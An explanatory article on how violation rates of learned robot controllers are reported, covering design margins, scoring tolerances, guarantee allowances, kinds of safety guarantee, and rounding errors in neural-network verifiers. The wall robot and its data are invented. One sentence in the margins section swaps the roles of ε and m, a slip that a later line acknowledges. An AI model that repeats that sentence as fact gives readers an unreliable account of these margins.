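# Reporting safety violations of learned controllers when small ones are excluded by a tolerance

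## Constraints, violations and the three margins that share one name

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands, such as voltages for the motors of a robot arm or valve settings for a chemical reactor. A learned controller gets all or part of its rule for doing this from training rather than from an engineer's equations. It is commonly a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs a new command many times a second. Training can produce skilful behaviour on tasks that nobody knows how to describe in equations, but by itself it does not guarantee that the machine will respect its limits. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) include two of the best-known training methods for such networks in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated control tasks, and note that neither guarantees that constraints hold.

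Engineers therefore test the machine in episodes. In each episode, it starts from some initial state and works at its task for a fixed time or until it finishes, while a computer records the state at regular instants called time steps. An evaluator then counts the breaches of the safety limit and reports a violation rate. Evaluators often leave out breaches shallower than some small tolerance, arguing that sensors are noisy and models imperfect, and the remaining rate may be "nearly zero". How strongly this rate supports a claim of safety depends on where the tolerance came from and which breaches it excludes. Readers often cannot tell, because papers use "margin" and ε for several quantities with different purposes.

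### The limit, and how far past it

In this example, a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.50 m from a wall. The robot and all its measurements, here and in later sections, are invented.

Control engineers write such a rule as a constraint function h of the machine's state. The function is zero or positive when the machine meets the constraint and negative when it violates it. For the robot, h is the gap to the wall minus 0.50 m. At a gap of 0.62 m, h is 0.12 m; at 0.44 m, h is −0.06 m. The choice of sign is a convention, and Yuan and colleagues use the opposite one, in which a positive number marks a violation.

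In the simplest usage, the safe set is the set of all states with h at or above zero, which can include states where a violation is already unavoidable. A robot 0.51 m from the wall and driving straight at it has a positive h, but its brakes may be too weak to stop it in time. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) therefore use two terms in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. Their constraint set contains every state that obeys the rule. Their safe set is a part of the constraint set, chosen so that from any state in that part some sequence of commands keeps the machine there. For most robots this smaller set is hard to compute. Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) write in *Beyond Terminal Constraints* that computing it exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear systems, and that numerical approximations, including neural networks, compromise the guarantee. Readers need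 to know which set a paper means, because a machine can leave the smaller one without yet having broken the rule. In the wall example, a violation always means that the robot is closer to the wall than 0.50 m.

Violation depth is how far h lies below zero. For the robot this is a length, so a depth of 60 mm means the robot is 60 mm too close. Many constraint functions have no such unit. If the designer had divided by the limit and written h as gap/0.50 m − 1, the safe set would be the same, but a robot 60 mm too close would have a depth of 0.12 instead of 0.06, and a tolerance of 0.02 would exclude violations of up to 10 mm instead of 20 mm. Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026), in *On the Degree of Safety*, prove a stronger result for states inside the safe set. Given one valid function of the kind that safety proofs use, they can build another for the same set that takes any chosen positive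 values at any finite number of interior points. Their theorem does not cover states outside the set, but the rescaling example shows that depth there is arbitrary too. Only the sign of h is the same in every version. An evaluator who reports depth should convert it to millimetres, newtons or degrees wherever the constraint allows.

### How a controller keeps h above zero

A set is forward invariant under a controller if every run that starts in the set stays in it. This property depends on both the machine and the controller, so changing the controller can destroy it. Safety theorems for controllers usually prove forward invariance or a weaker form of it.

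The standard route to it is the barrier condition, which limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α h

Here α is a positive constant with the unit "per second" (the general theory allows any suitable increasing function of h in place of αh). Take α = 1 per second. At 1.50 m from the wall, h is 1.00 m and the robot may approach at up to 1.00 m/s. At 0.60 m it may approach at up to 0.10 m/s, and at 0.50 m it may not approach at all. h can shrink no faster than an exponential decay that never reaches zero. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (Bahati, Ong and Ames, 2023) notes that this is a cautious way to get invariance, since it restricts the speed of approach as well as the motion at the limit. The condition also helps after a violation, because if h is −0.06 m, the right-hand side is positive and the robot must back away at 0.06 m/s or faster. *Control Barrier Functions*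 (2019), a standard reference on the method, prefers functions of this type partly because they remain well defined outside the safe set.

Two kinds of mechanism use such conditions. The first is a safety filter, which sits between the learned controller and the motors. It checks each proposed command and lets it through if the machine can remain safe. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback command or the nearest command that satisfies the barrier condition.

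At every step, model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the machine to search for the sequence of commands that minimizes an objective function over a short horizon while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. It applies only the first command, then takes a new measurement and solves the problem again.

### Three margins

All of this assumes an accurate model, a good measurement of the state and a controller that reacts without delay. Real machines don't fully meet any of these conditions, and some cross the limit even though their filter or planner worked as designed. People add a margin for these errors in three places.

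The design margin, η, is the distance before the limit at which the designer programs the machine to stop. Papers also call it back-off or constraint tightening. With η = 20 mm, the robot aims to come no nearer than 0.52 m. Gracia, Krupa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems*, measured the effect of such a margin. They used an industrial computer to control a simulated chemical reactor with a temperature ceiling of 117 °C and minimum levels for product concentration and output. Without back-off, 96.9% of 1,156 test runs were free of violations. With the back-off they chose, which included 1.5 °C on the temperature, the share rose to 99.5%. However, some targets now lay beyond the tightened limits, and the reactor settled short of them. In both cases a violation meant crossing the original limits,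 since a design margin changes how the machine behaves without changing how violations are counted.

The scoring tolerance, ε, works the opposite way. The evaluator sets it, it lies outside the limit, and it doesn't affect the machine's behaviour during the test. With ε = 20 mm, a robot that must stay 0.5 m from the wall still passes if it comes within 0.48 m. Some scoring tolerances are far smaller. In *Risk-Triggered Search*, Deng, Lan and colleagues (2026) apply one to every controller they compare, and for their robot-arm task it is a millionth of a metre, which allows for little more than rounding error in the geometry. The labelled tolerance may not be the only allowance, however. In another of their tasks, a disk moves between two rooms on a screen, and ε is 0.001 pixels, but the rule itself permits a penetration of 0.5 pixels in a single step before ε is added. The total allowance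 per step is therefore 0.501 pixels, about five hundred times the number in the column headed "tolerance".

The guarantee allowance, m, also lies outside the limit. It is the deepest violation still possible when all the safety theorem's assumptions hold, and it is determined by the size of the errors assumed in the theorem, not chosen by an evaluator. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) gave the idea its present form. It described the usual remedy for disturbances as leaving some buffer, with no method for estimating how large it should be. It replaced the guarantee that h never falls below zero with a guarantee that h never falls below −m, where m grows with the largest disturbance.

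In their worked example, the state x should stay at or below 2. With a controller that is safe when there is no disturbance, a constant disturbance of 1 makes x grow without bound. After they add a corrective term, x provably stays below 2 plus a quarter of the squared disturbance, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1. This is only an upper bound. In their equations, when x = 2 and the disturbance is 1, x decreases from the limit at a rate of 14. An allowance can sometimes be avoided. Bahati and colleagues start from a theorem that includes one, for controllers that update only at intervals, and then strengthen the controller until the original limit holds with m = 0. They regard even small violations as potentially catastrophic.

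With an η of 20 mm, the robot's target stays at 0.52 m, while an ε or m of 20 mm applies to a robot at 0.48 m. If a report mentions only "a 20 mm safety margin", readers can't tell which of these two positions, 40 mm apart, it means. Although ε and m lie on the same side of the limit, ε comes from the theorem and m is chosen by the evaluator. If the theorem allows 5 mm and the evaluator forgives 20 mm, a 12 mm violation contradicts the theorem but is still recorded as a pass. The size of m for the wall robot is calculated later from its speed, sensors and update rate.

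Papers use the symbol ε for different margins. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026), ε is a design margin that tightens the safety constraint during learning. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the "constraint violation tolerance" ε is a training setting that lets the penalty for violations relax once the controller nearly meets its constraint. This tolerance affects the controller's behaviour; with a violation budget of zero, raising it from 0 to 0.0001 increased the reward from 13.3 to 28.4 and the violation cost from 0.8 to 1.8.

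Statistical work also uses ε for a probability. In *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), the "violation threshold ε" is the accepted chance of exceeding a cost limit. Gracia and colleagues write ε = 0.03 for a probability, η for their back-off, and ε with subscripts for the point at which their solver may stop. An ε of 0.02 could therefore mean 20 mm in one paper and one run in fifty in another. From here on, ε is always a depth, p is the chance that a new episode violates the constraint, and 1 − β is the confidence level of a test's bound on p.

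### The wall test

The evaluator runs the robot for 1,000 episodes of 20 s each. An instrument outside the robot measures the true gap 50 times a second, to within 2 mm, which gives 1,000 steps per episode and a million in all.

In 960 episodes h never falls below zero. In the other 40 it does, for a total of 600 steps, or 12 seconds out of more than five and a half hours. In 37 of those 40, the maximum depth is between 3 and 18 mm, which exceeds the instrument's error, so the robot really was too close. The other three reach depths of 60, 75 and 110 mm, and in the worst of them the robot came within 0.39 m of the wall.

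Now the evaluator applies a scoring tolerance of 20 mm. The 37 shallow episodes drop out. The three deep ones stay, but only for the 45 steps in which the robot was more than 20 mm over the limit. The strict violation rate counts every breach, with ε = 0; the tolerance-adjusted violation rate counts only those deeper than ε. Either can be a share of episodes or a share of time steps:

| | Share of episodes | Share of time steps |
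|---|---|---|
| Strict (ε = 0) | 40 of 1,000 = 4% | 600 of 1,000,000 = 0.06% |
| Tolerance-adjusted (ε = 20 mm) | 3 of 1,000 = 0.3% | 45 of 1,000,000 = 0.0045% |

The largest figure is almost 900 times the smallest, and all four come from the same robot on the same runs. Each way of counting has respectable precedents. Yuan and colleagues plot the fraction of time that a controller spends in violation. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, includes the share of episodes with any violation, but cautions that this measure does not distinguish a single brief violation from a sustained or repeated one. The share of time steps also has a weakness, because it depends on how long the evaluator lets the robot run. If the robot stood still for another 20 s at the end of every episode, the share would fall from 0.06% to 0.03% with no change in how the robot behaves near the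 wall.

There is also a fair case for making some allowance for depth. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) object in *SafeVLA-Bench* that, with a limit of 200 newtons, a yes-or-no verdict treats a 201-newton contact the same as a 500-newton impact. However, they still count the 201-newton contact, and they report the depth of the worst violation alongside the rate. The adjusted rates in the wall test can instead understate deep violations, because the 0.3% rate would be the same if the three deep episodes had stopped at 21 mm. All four percentages are calculated correctly, and which one is relevant to the robot's safety claim depends on what was promised.

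## Reading what the guarantee promises

The wall robot broke its limit in 40 of 1,000 episodes. Whether this contradicts its safety guarantee depends on what the guarantee covers. "Provably safe" may mean that the machine never crosses the limit, that it never crosses it by more than a set depth, that it crosses it in no more than a set share of episodes, or that it keeps an average cost within a budget. The 40 episodes would refute the first claim but could be consistent with the last.

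### No violation at all

The strictest guarantee is forward invariance of the original safe set. With x(t) for the state at time t:

if h(x(0)) ≥ 0, then h(x(t)) ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0

The guarantee is false if h drops below zero at any moment in a run that began inside the set. The depth and duration of the violation don't matter, so a 3 mm breach counts as much as a 110 mm one.

Most proofs of this kind use the barrier condition. The theorem in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) is typical. It requires the machine to follow the model's equations exactly, and the controller to be continuous and to choose a command that satisfies the barrier condition at every state. It's easy to overlook that such a command must exist. In the paper's pendulum example, the safe set is an ellipse of permitted angles and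 angular velocities. If the designer drops one term from the formula for this set, it is still an ellipse, but at its extreme angles the motor has no immediate effect on h. The condition fails there, so the theorem doesn't apply to that set with any controller.

For machines under random disturbances, the equivalent guarantee is that h stays at or above zero with probability one, or "almost surely". *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists several constraints of this form. In a test, this guarantee is interpreted the same way as strict invariance, because even a single real violation has probability zero under the theorem.

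### No violation deeper than m

Suppose that the motors don't deliver exactly what the controller commands, and call the difference the disturbance d. Kolathaya and Ames define a safe set as input-to-state safe if a larger set around it is forward invariant for every disturbance up to some stated size. The larger set contains all states with

h(x) + γ(‖d‖∞) ≥ 0

Here ‖d‖∞ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. The guarantee allowance is therefore m = γ(‖d‖∞).

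The proof shows why this theorem never covered the original set. The designer adds a corrective term to the command, with a strength set by a constant c. (The papers write ε₀ for c.) Let g be how strongly a command changes h, and δ the upper limit on the disturbance. The correction raises dh/dt by g²/c, and the disturbance lowers it by at most gδ. Since g²/c − gδ + cδ²/4 is a perfect square, the net loss is never more than cδ²/4, whatever g is. The barrier condition becomes

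dh/dt ≥ −αh − cδ²/4

At h = 0 the right-hand side is still negative, so the proof doesn't rule out h falling below zero. The right-hand side reaches zero only at h = −m, where m = cδ²/(4α), and h can't fall below that point. To refute the theorem, an evaluator has to find h below −m in a run where the disturbance stayed within δ.

This type of guarantee needs a numerical value for δ. Kolathaya and Ames regard the version that covers disturbances of any size as less interesting, because a large disturbance permits states far into the unsafe zone. In *Safety Margins of Inverse Optimal ISSf Controllers*, Lyu, Hong and colleagues (2025) restate the property as a bound on the largest violation, measured as the distance from the state to the safe set, and show that the two forms are equivalent. Their form is easier to read because rescaling h doesn't change the distance. They also distinguish the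 property from "robust safety", which assumes that the disturbance stays within a known range. Robust methods typically aim to keep the original set invariant, which makes their behaviour more cautious and means that a violation of any depth counts against them.

With a constant c, the designer can make m small only by making c small, and the correction then pushes the machine away from the limit even when it is nowhere near it. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let c vary with h instead, for example as c(h) = c₀e^(λh). The correction is then strong near the limit and weak far inside it. The enlarged set becomes

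h + c(h)δ²/(4α) ≥ 0

and −m is the value of h at which the left-hand side is zero. The proof requires that c never decreases as h grows.

In their 2022 paper, Alan and colleagues tested this version on a full-size truck that had to keep its distance while a vehicle ahead braked hard. Here h is the gap minus a minimum that depends on both speeds, so a negative h means that the truck is too close for its speed, which need not be a collision. They made three runs with each setting and took δ to be 4.5 m/s². Four of their nine settings show how far a guarantee and a result can differ:

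| c₀ (s³/m) | λ (1/m) | Lowest h the theorem allows | Lowest h measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −4.38 m | 0.35 m |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.80 m | −1.27 m |
| 4 | 0 | −202.50 m | 1.02 m |
| 5 | 0 | −253.13 m | −0.45 m |

With the second setting, the truck broke the original limit by 1.27 m without contradicting the theorem. With the third, it kept to the limit, but the theorem would have allowed a shortfall of 202.5 m. Alan and colleagues call the guarantees with λ = 0 nearly meaningless, and the truck's good behaviour in that row is an experimental result that the theorem does not explain.

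A designer can also turn this type of guarantee into a strict one. Alan and colleagues (2021) suggest applying the theorem to a smaller set, chosen so that its enlarged version fits inside the original. If the theorem allows the wall robot a 5 mm violation, the designer can give the filter a limit of 0.505 m. The enlarged set then ends at 0.500 m, so any violation of the original limit contradicts the theorem. Readers therefore need to check which limit the theorem's h refers to. They also need to distinguish m, which the theorem fixes, from the scoring tolerance ε, which the evaluator chooses. An earlier sentence reversed these roles by mistake.

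### A bound on how often

Some guarantees limit the chance of a violation and leave its depth open:

P(h(x(t)) < 0 at some time in the episode) ≤ p

Wachi and colleagues call this a joint chance constraint. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier function for noisy systems that gives a probability of this kind. The paper also gives conditions for safety with probability one.

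No single episode can refute such a bound, not even the one in which the robot came within 0.39 m of the wall. Too many violating episodes can. If the guarantee was p = 5%, then 40 violations in 1,000 episodes are in line with it. If it was p = 1%, the evaluator should expect about ten, and 40 is far more than bad luck would produce. (Closer cases need the confidence bounds that come later.)

The evaluator must count the same event that the theorem bounds. Here p bounds the rate of all violations, including shallow ones, so an evaluator who compares the tolerance-adjusted rate of 0.3% with p = 1% will report that the guarantee held, although the strict rate of 4% refutes it.

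A guarantee that limits the probability of a violation per time step is also much weaker than one that sets the same limit per episode. By Boole's inequality, which Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two, the chance of at least one violation in an episode is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. In the wall test, episodes had 1,000 steps, so a guarantee of "at most 0.06% per step" would allow violations in up to 60% of episodes. The measured share was only 4% because the unsafe steps were clustered, with about 15 in each violating episode.

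The chance of a violation also depends on the length of the episode, so a value of p given without a duration can't be compared with any test. Suppose h starts at 3 and moves purely at random, as Brownian motion with a variance of 1 per second. The chance that it crosses zero is about 0.3% in the first second and about 76% in the first 100 seconds.

### A bound on average cost

Much research on safe training uses constrained Markov decision processes. In this framework the machine receives a reward and incurs a cost at each step, and training seeks the highest expected reward whose expected total cost stays within a budget b:

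E[ Σ wᵗ c(t) ] ≤ b

Here c(t) is the cost at step t and w is a discount factor of at most 1. Wachi and colleagues call this one of the most popular formulations, and many well-known training algorithms build on it.

Suppose each step in violation adds 1 to the wall robot's cost, with no discount and a budget of 1 per episode. Its average cost in the test was 600/1,000 = 0.6, so it complied. A robot that crossed the limit for a single step in every episode would also comply, although its strict violation rate would be 100% of episodes. A robot that spent one whole episode in a thousand in violation, and never crossed the limit otherwise, would comply too. Steps with zero cost leave room in the average for steps in violation. Discounting loosens the constraint further, because with w = 0.99 a violation in the last of 1,000 steps adds only about 0.00004. Only an average cost that exceeds the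 budget b by more than chance can explain refutes the guarantee.

A second kind of offsetting occurs during training, when the controller changes from episode to episode. Let V(t) be the expected cost of the controller in use in episode t. Researchers add up its excess over the budget in two ways:

weak violation = Σ (V(t) − b)

strong violation = Σ max(0, V(t) − b)

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish the two measures and point out that a bound on the strong one implies a bound on the weak one, but not the reverse, because the weak sum allows "error cancellations". Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, give a simple case in which the expected cost alternates between a small amount a above the budget and the same amount below it. The weak sum never exceeds a,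 even though half of the rounds are over budget, while the strong sum after T rounds is aT/2. With a = 0.5 and 1,000 rounds, the weak violation is at most 0.5 and the strong violation is 250.

Standard algorithms produce such patterns because they adjust the penalty on cost according to how far past costs were above or below the limit, so rounds below the limit can offset rounds above it. Pandit and colleagues instead recompute the penalty in each round from current estimates alone. They tested this method on a supervisor that learns which ready-made controller to use for a simulated quadrotor or building, and strong violation was 6 to 9 times lower than with the standard methods.

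*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* reaches a strong bound with a design margin that shrinks during training, in proportion to t^(−1/6). The margin is widest at the start, when the learner has the least data. Earlier proofs with margins offset the total error against the total margin, which is again a form of cancellation. The new proof bounds the violation in each episode separately, by the learning error minus the margin, or by zero if the margin is larger. The margin shrinks slowly enough that it eventually covers the error in that episode and every episode after that. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total strong violation then stops growing. For the best earlier method that also gives a guarantee for the final controller, the bound grows as T^(6/7), or about sevenfold when training lasts ten times as long.

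The constant in that title's "near-constant" can be large. It includes every violation from the early episodes, and the proof's bound on the number of those episodes contains the episode length to the ninth power.

Individual runs can exceed the budget even when the strong violation is zero, because V(t) is an average over all the runs that one controller could produce. Pandit and colleagues note the same problem with averaging over operating conditions, since a controller may exceed the budget with some payloads and stay below it with others. They also prove a second result in which the budget holds in every condition. The budget in the proof may also differ from the nominal one. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) contains one theorem for a budget relaxed to b + τ and another for a budget tightened to b − Δ. An expected cost slightly above b is unsurprising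 under the first theorem but counts against the second.

### What a violation proves

Each of these guarantees holds only for machines that meet the theorem's assumptions. If a test contradicts the theorem's conclusion by more than the measurement error, there are three possible explanations, all of which occur in practice: an assumption failed, the controller under test differs from the one in the theorem, or the proof is wrong.

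In the truck's case, the theorem was sound, but its assumption that the truck responds instantly to commands was false. Before adding any correction, Alan and colleagues ran a plain barrier controller, which kept h above zero in simulation but repeatedly failed to do so on the road. They compared the commanded acceleration with the acceleration the truck achieved and found a delay that caused mismatches of around 4 m/s². When they fed the recorded mismatch into the simulation, the violations appeared there too.

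For the experiments in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, Zuo, Wang and He multiplied the theorem's margin by 0.00001 to make training less cautious. Violations stayed near zero, which is a useful practical result, but these runs neither support nor contradict the theorem because it doesn't cover a margin that small.

Wrong proofs are probably rarer, but they can go unnoticed for years. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) states that a barrier condition on the expected change of h keeps a noisy system safe forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with Brownian motion that starts at the limit. Its expected change is zero, which satisfies the condition, yet at any later moment it is below the limit with probability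 one half. The original proof moves forward in time from one crossing of a small positive level to the next, but Brownian motion crosses such a level infinitely often in an instant, so the proof never gets past the first crossing. Five other papers had used the guarantee before it was refuted. The 2023 paper also proves the guarantee under a corrected condition, which requires the push away from the limit to grow without bound as h approaches zero.

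A low violation rate isn't enough to satisfy a guarantee of strict invariance or of a maximum depth. Both cover every run that meets the assumptions, so the 960 clean episodes of the wall test don't offset the other 40. Developers often reply that slight violations are to be expected because the real robot differs slightly from the ideal one in the theorem. This is reasonable, but it replaces the strict guarantee with one that has an allowance, and it needs a value for m. If m turned out to be 20 mm, the 37 shallow episodes would be within the guarantee, but the three deep ones would still contradict it. Without a calculated m, the reply is a guess about the cause. The developers could also drop the claim of invariance and report a violation probability, but their evidence would then be the test alone, without support from the theorem.

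| Guarantee | What it allows | What "nearly zero" means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict invariance | No violation of any depth | The guarantee failed in this test, since one real violation is enough |
| Invariance of an enlarged set | Any number of violations up to depth m, and none deeper | The strict rate doesn't matter; the rate of violations deeper than m must be exactly zero |
| Bound on violation probability | Violations of any depth in a share p of episodes | Possibly just what the theorem promised, if the strict rate per episode is in line with p for episodes of the same length |
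| Bound on expected cumulative cost | Frequent brief violations or rare long ones, within an average budget | Little by itself; the figure to compare with the budget is the average cost |

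## Checking the tolerances inside a proof or verification tool

Guarantees for learned controllers often rest on a computation, because a neural network has too many terms for a proof by hand. A program looks for a state that breaks the claim, and the developers call the claim proved if the program shows that no such state exists. Computers work with limited precision, so the program needs either a numerical tolerance or some other way of accounting for its errors. Readers should look for this before they look at the evaluator's ε, since "verified" can mean that the limit holds everywhere or only at the points the program tried. (The solver inside a safety filter has a tolerance too, but it acts while the machine runs and belongs with the errors calculated in the next section.)

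### A tolerance that can only cause false alarms

One family of tools takes a formula and determines whether any values make it true. If the formula describes the unsafe states, the good answer is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such values exist. Once formulas can include functions such as sine, no algorithm can settle every case exactly. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, made the problem solvable for variables with bounded ranges by loosening one of the two answers. The user picks a small positive number δ, which has nothing to do with the disturbance limit δ of the previous section, and the tool returns one of these:

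- **Unsatisfiable:** no values make the formula true.
- **δ-satisfiable:** some values make a loosened formula true, in which each equation or inequality may be off by up to δ. For example, x = 0 becomes |x| ≤ δ.

The first answer is exact. If both are correct, the tool may return either.

Suppose the wall robot has its 20 mm design margin, starts 1.50 m from the wall and approaches its stopping point at 0.52 m exponentially. In metres, h(t) = 0.02 + 0.98e^(−t). The formula for an unsafe state during a 20-second episode is

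there is a t between 0 and 20 such that 0.02 + 0.98e^(−t) < 0

The original formula, h < 0, is false because h never drops below 0.02. With δ = 0.01, the loosened inequality h < 0.01 is also false, so the tool must return "unsatisfiable". With δ = 0.03, the loosened inequality becomes true after about five seconds, and the tool may return "δ-satisfiable", which is a false alarm. If a programming error moves the stopping point to 0.49 m, the robot crosses the limit, the original formula is true, and the tool must return "δ-satisfiable" whatever the value of δ.

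A large δ can therefore cause a false alarm but never a false assurance. Like a design margin, it applies on the safe side of the limit. A δ of 20 mm can trigger an alarm about a robot 0.51 m from the wall, while a scoring tolerance of 20 mm passes a robot at 0.49 m. Gao and colleagues defend the false alarms by arguing that a system can hardly count as safe if a small perturbation would make it unsafe. As with ε, the distance in millimetres that corresponds to a given δ depends on how the designer scales h.

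This protection depends on how the user poses the question. If the user instead asks whether some command keeps h at or above zero, the encouraging answer is the loosened one, and the command the tool finds may let h fall to −δ. A report should say in words what the formula describes and which answer the tool returned.

An "unsatisfiable" result is also exact only for the model in the formula, and only if the tool is correct. These tools divide the range of values into boxes, calculate bounds on the formula over each box, and discard the boxes that cannot contain a solution. Gao and colleagues prove that the method fails if it discards a box that contains a real solution. Careless rounding could cause a tool to discard such a box.

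### Verifiers that ignore rounding

Many verifiers for neural networks have no δ. They prove a statement about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but in practice networks use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 instead of 1. The rounded result also depends on the order of operations, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two processors.

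Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that floating-point errors can invalidate a proof. They trained image classifiers and used MIPVerify, a verifier meant either to prove that no small change to an image alters its label or to find a change that does. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random changes of about two ten-millionths to the pixels. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the network's arithmetic. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out.

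A second verifier, CROWN, uses looser bounds and did not certify any of the dimmed images. Jia and Rinard then succeeded in building a network that CROWN wrongly certified. They also reject the possible fix of verifying a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the difference. The same objection applies to any safety margin that a developer adds to a verified result without calculating the error it has to cover.

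### The 2025 competition and later tests

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an annual competition in which developers compare their verifiers. Some of its benchmarks are directly relevant to learned controllers. In one, cersyve, verifiers check whether a learned safety certificate respects the constraints and gives forward invariance over a whole bounded state space, for nine control tasks with two to six state variables.

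A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When tools gave conflicting results, a tool that reported a violation had to supply an input as proof. The organizers ran the network on that input themselves with a standard program, onnxruntime, and ignored any output the tool had reported. This is a good rule for counterexamples, but it doesn't catch every false "verified" result. The organizers usually did not know the right answer, so a false "verified" could go unpenalized if no other tool found a counterexample.

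In replays, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organizers therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property in the replay, and the second allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. In the main track, the count of incorrect results (which includes missing counterexamples) rose from 62 to 495. SobolBox accounted for most of the increase, going from 55 to 437. It samples inputs and refines the extremes it finds, and its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" verdicts as unsound. The other tools' combined count rose from 7 to 58.

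For each tool, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of errors rose, so all the new errors were claims that a property held. Some of these claims may be true in exact arithmetic, since the accepted counterexample could fall just short of a violation. But the tolerance counted against claims of safety, whereas a scoring tolerance in a robot test counts in their favor.

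A tolerance can also be part of the property that a tool verifies. In another of the competition's benchmarks, a network predicts settings for a power grid, and the tools must check whether its worst violation of the grid's limits stays below a threshold. The benchmark's designers adjusted that threshold according to whether a simple attack could easily find a larger violation. "Verified" then means that no violation exceeds the threshold, so readers need to know the threshold's size and how the designers chose it.

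A tool can do well in the competition even if its proofs are vulnerable to rounding. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot (2026) took nine tasks with known answers from a competition benchmark. They switched off the quick searches for counterexamples that most tools run first, leaving only the proof methods. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, had made no recorded errors there, but now declared two networks safe even though they had counterexamples. The GPU version of another tool, PyRAT, made the same two mistakes. PyRAT's slower version rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes its proofs sound, but it solved only one of the nine tasks within five minutes. Nine tasks are too few to estimate an error rate.

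The deployed network rounds too, so careful rounding inside the verifier is not enough. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular precision or order of operations. None of the verifiers they tested reliably detected it. They conclude that a sound verifier has to model the environment in which the network will run.

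*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) measures how much this matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. Murray tested a certifier that does its own arithmetic exactly and has a formal proof of correctness. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only for input changes from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, far smaller than any of practical interest. At the usual sizes, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search refuted none of the certificates for ordinary test images.

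Murray then altered one network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two steps almost cancel, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. In 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers caused rounding errors, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. Murray's remedy is to add a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs to the certifier's usual check. He proved the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that applies it is unverified.

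Another approach is to verify the code that actually runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for general program verifiers on 912 tasks. In one configuration, the verifier ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

For an ordinary controller whose commands vary smoothly, rounding errors this small cannot plausibly explain even a 3 mm violation by the wall robot. Rounding matters mainly because it can invalidate a claimed proof, especially when the network comes from someone with a reason to cheat. Anyone who relies on a verifier should report the tool and its settings, and whether the proof covers the precision and hardware of the deployed controller.

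### From grid points to every state

The gap can be much larger when a program checks a learned barrier function only at selected states. Developers often train a network to serve as h by penalizing it at sampled states where it breaks the barrier condition. Even if the penalty falls to zero, the condition may fail between the samples. Some developers settle for a statistical certificate, which bounds the probability of failure. To show that the condition holds at every state, developers need to know how fast its value can change from one state to the next.

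A Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input, supplies this. If the condition holds with some slack at each sample, and the constant is small enough that the slack cannot run out before the next sample, the condition holds everywhere. Gao and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that their procedures can exist. For a single equation f = 0, they choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ/4 between any state and its nearest grid point, and calculate f at each grid point to within δ/8. If every calculated value is at least δ/2 away from zero, the true value is at least δ/8 away everywhere, so the equation has no solution.

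Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, build the Lipschitz term into the training. They divide the state space into triangles, or their equivalent in higher dimensions, with sampled states at the corners, and learn a barrier function that is linear on each one. At every corner the barrier condition has to hold with at least this much to spare:

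b · L · c

Here b is the steepest slope allowed for the barrier function, L is the Lipschitz constant of the machine's motion over one time step, and c is the size of the triangle, including differences between the commands at its corners. The product limits how far the barrier function's next value can be from the value predicted from the corners, so the check at the corners covers the whole triangle.

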